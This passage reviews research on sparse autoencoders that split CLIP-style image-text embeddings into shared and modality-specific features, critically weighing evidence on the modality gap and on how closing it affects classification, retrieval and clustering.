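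The split also depends on the kind of SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared several kinds on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. Standard SAEs mostly learned one-sided features. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, learned many that responded to both images and texts, even without information about which image belonged to which caption. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) does use matching pairs, encouraging an image and its caption to activate the same group of features. It also randomly masks parts of the input across the two modalities during training.

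### An autoencoder that favors shared features

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. They define a feature's energy as its average squared activation, and assume that a truly shared feature $k$ has the same energy on images as on texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

For instance, a feature that has an activation of 2 on a tenth of the images and a tenth of the captions has an energy of 0.4 on both sides. They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. To apply it, they train a matching-pursuit SAE with an extra term in the loss:

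$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i^{\text{img}}\cdot z_i^{\text{txt}}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{img}}$ and $z_i^{\text{txt}}$ are the feature activations of a matching image and caption, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch. Their dot product is 0 if the image activates only an image-dog feature and the caption only a text-dog feature, and 1 if both activate only a shared dog feature.

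This term is stricter than the assumption because it rewards features that match pair by pair, which also makes their energy equal. A feature that was active on half the images and half the captions, but never on both members of a pair, would have equal energy but gain nothing from the term. The term had almost no effect when its strength $\beta$ was below about 0.0001, and when $\beta$ was above 0.001, the SAE always learned useless features that were active on every input.

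Dhimoïla and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by building artificial embeddings from 20 active features each, with similarities like those in CLIP. In one dataset, each shared concept had practically the same direction in images and texts, while in a control dataset, every concept had clearly different directions in the two. The table shows how well each SAE recovered the true features. Matching accuracy is the average cosine similarity between the activations of the true features and those of their best learned counterparts.

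| Artificial data | SAE | Distance from true directions (lower is better) | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | Standard | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Shared directions | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Separate directions | Standard | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Separate directions | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |

With shared directions, the aligned SAE did much better than the standard one, but its score of 0.52 is far from full recovery, and both SAEs were given the true number of features. With separate directions, the extra term made little difference, so it did not create false shared features there.

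### Removing the one-sided features

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both kinds of SAE on a million LAION embeddings from each of six models. They counted a feature as shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy came from images. This definition is generous, since a shared feature can get 19 times as much energy from images as from text, or the reverse. But they report that most features were either close to balanced or drew almost all their energy from one of the two.

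The one-sided features with the most energy were near copies of one another. Those for text had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and no two were ever active together. They work like a single constant added to every caption's embedding, and a similar group does the same for images, so this part of the dictionary is largely the offset between the mean image and text embeddings. Some weaker one-sided features have recognizable meanings, such as badly cropped pictures for images and lists of names for text.

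Dhimoïla and colleagues claim that the shared features carry the entire alignment between images and texts, and that the one-sided features fully explain the gap. As part of their evidence for the first claim, they divide the total bridge score for pairs with at least one shared feature by the total for pairs of one-sided features. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, this ratio was 0.33 for the standard SAE and 4.23 for the aligned one. In SigLIP 2 it rose only from 0.71 to 1.48, so pairs of one-sided features still account for about 40% of the total. The claim that shared features carry the entire alignment is therefore too strong, at least by this measure.

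They also rebuilt the embeddings without the one-sided features. If the image-only part of an embedding is at right angles to every text embedding, removing it can't change which text matches best. The table compares embeddings rebuilt from all features with those rebuilt from the shared features only. It gives the share of LAION and COCO images and captions whose partner ranked first among 256 candidates.

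| Model | LAION | COCO | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.2% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 43.0% | 35.0% → 34.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.9% → 89.1% | 56.6% → 53.6% | 47.2% → 47.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.2% → 93.3% | 61.7% → 57.5% | 40.0% → 40.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.4% → 96.4% | 67.8% → 63.3% | 50.4% → 52.4% |
| SigLIP, size B | 90.7% → 90.1% | 63.6% → 58.1% | 46.6% → 48.1% |
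| SigLIP 2, size B | 30.7% → 31.3% | 63.6% → 60.0% | 44.8% → 46.0% |

Removing the one-sided features hardly lowers zero-shot accuracy, but every model gets worse on COCO, and the smallest CLIP model loses 12 points on LAION. The removal is therefore not harmless in general, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe it that way. Rebuilding the embeddings from 20 features had also already lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20 to 30 points, from the 60% to 75% that the original embeddings reach. The part that the SAE failed to rebuild could include alignment that neither group of features captures.

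The claim about the gap has better support. Removing the one-sided features reduced the distance between CLIP's image and text means on LAION from 0.72 to 0.04. The nearest-neighbor test could still separate image from text embeddings with 99% accuracy after centering, but with only 63% after the features were removed, where 50% would mean complete mixing. Removing the features also lowered accuracy on COCO by an average of 5.2 points, while centering raised it by 0.4.

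Removing one-sided features is more useful for searches that combine a picture with words. In the FashionIQ benchmark, each query pairs a picture of a garment with a description of how the wanted garment differs. Adding the full text embedding to the image embedding gives a vector unlike that of any real picture. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text's shared features, the combined vectors were more like image embeddings and search accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all six models.

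### Does the penalty create what it finds?

An SAE trained to activate the same features for both members of a pair will tend to produce shared features. The artificial control shows that the penalty doesn't force this result when the directions are clearly different. But the experiment covers only the two extremes. If CLIP had one direction for dogs in images and a slightly different one for dogs in texts, with a cosine similarity of, say, 0.9, the penalty might merge them into a single feature with only slightly worse reconstruction. This case most needs testing, because Papadimitriou and colleagues describe such nearly shared directions.

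Comparisons with other SAEs suggest that the penalty isn't necessary for finding shared features. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained an ordinary top-k SAE without it. Its bridge-score ratio was 1.98, compared with 0.33 for their unpenalized matching-pursuit SAE. Removing the top-k SAE's one-sided features lowered retrieval accuracy by 5 points, compared with 12 for the aligned SAE. With a dictionary eight times larger, an unpenalized SAE with a batch-wise top-k limit had a ratio of 2.71, and the aligned SAE had 2.69. Part of the penalty's apparent benefit therefore comes from comparing the aligned SAE with one that splits concepts unusually often under these settings. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found many shared features with matching pursuit, which is at odds with the 0.33 ratio, though the two studies used different measures and dictionary sizes.

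*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Its sparse autoencoder has a penalty that applies only to image patches. The penalty groups patches that lie close together and attend to each other, then encourages each feature to cover a whole group and different groups to use different features. The share of features with matching visual and verbal explanations rose by 4.3% in one layer, although the penalty doesn't compare images with text and so can't have rewarded this agreement directly. But the gain is small, language models judged the explanations, and the vectors came from inside Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, not from CLIP's shared space.

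The evidence suggests that CLIP's embeddings contain many directions that work for both modalities, but it doesn't establish that the aligned SAE's list is the correct one. The aligned SAE explained 83.7% of the variance in the embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/32, and the standard SAE explained 85.9%, so reconstruction gives little reason to choose between one shared dog feature and two separate ones.

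### When closing the gap helps

Early results are mixed on whether the gap does harm. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings to change the gap, CLIP did best on CIFAR-10 with a larger gap than the original, gaining 0.7 points, and on EuroSAT with a smaller one, gaining 2.4 points. Schrodi and colleagues found that, across 98 models, those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but model size and similar factors explained this. After controlling for these factors, smaller gaps went with better performance. However, when they closed the gap in a trained model by deleting the coordinates where image and text embeddings differed most, accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered as they deleted more.

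Sharma and Saxena showed that the outcome depends on how one closes the gap and then reads the embeddings. They compared four operations, three of which act only on the main direction of separation. The table shows average changes from the original embeddings. Ordinary retrieval searches only images or only texts, while mixed retrieval, scored from 0 to 1, searches a collection of both.

| Operation | Classification | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
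|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average along the direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.13 |
| Delete the direction | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.14 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.12 |
| Mean-center fully and rescale | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.17 |

Subtracting an offset along the separating direction from an image embedding changes each class score by a different amount, because the class names don't all lie at the same position along that direction. The subtraction changed 27% of the predictions. Of all the pictures, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The separating direction therefore also affects the choice between classes, and on balance it helped, since subtracting the offset lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

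Rescaling further lowers accuracy in ordinary retrieval. Suppose that after the direction is removed, one caption's embedding has length 0.8 and a dot product of 0.40 with the image, and another's has length 0.6 and a dot product of 0.36. Rescaling both caption embeddings to length 1 changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.60, which reverses their order. Sharma and Saxena derived a correction from the geometry of the embeddings that recovered 95% of the lost accuracy. A single fixed correction for all models and datasets did almost as well on average.

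Reducing the gap helps mixed retrieval because the gap puts all items of the query's own type (image or text) first. When the correct results were of the other type, the original embeddings scored 0.0002. Deleting the main direction raised the score to 0.22 and full centering raised it to 0.24, while deleting a random direction had no effect. Sharma and Saxena also tested the rules for predicting such effects on a convolutional OpenCLIP model they had held out. The rules correctly predicted the direction of 10 of the 12 changes, but usually not the size.

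The gap also matters for clustering. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, point out that retrieval needs only the right order of similarities, while clustering depends on the distances themselves. A caption can be the best match for a picture of a cat and still lie too far away to join a cluster of cat pictures. In the paper's experiments, adding a loss that pulls matching pairs together and spreads the centers of the pairs apart improved clustering by several points and left retrieval about the same.

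A smaller distance between the image and text means can overstate how much the gap has closed, because the vectors may simply lie closer together overall. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, put small trained adapters on frozen encoders and turned the outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. This reduced the distance between the means by 97% to 99%, but such vectors tend to lie closer together anyway. When they divided the distance by the spread within each modality, the reduction was much smaller. For COCO and a linear adapter on FLAVA, an image-text model related to CLIP, this relative gap was 0.73 with ordinary outputs and 0.48 with the new ones. Retrieval was slightly worse with the new outputs, falling from 0.71 to 0.69 for finding images from text and from 0.64 to 0.59 for finding text from images.
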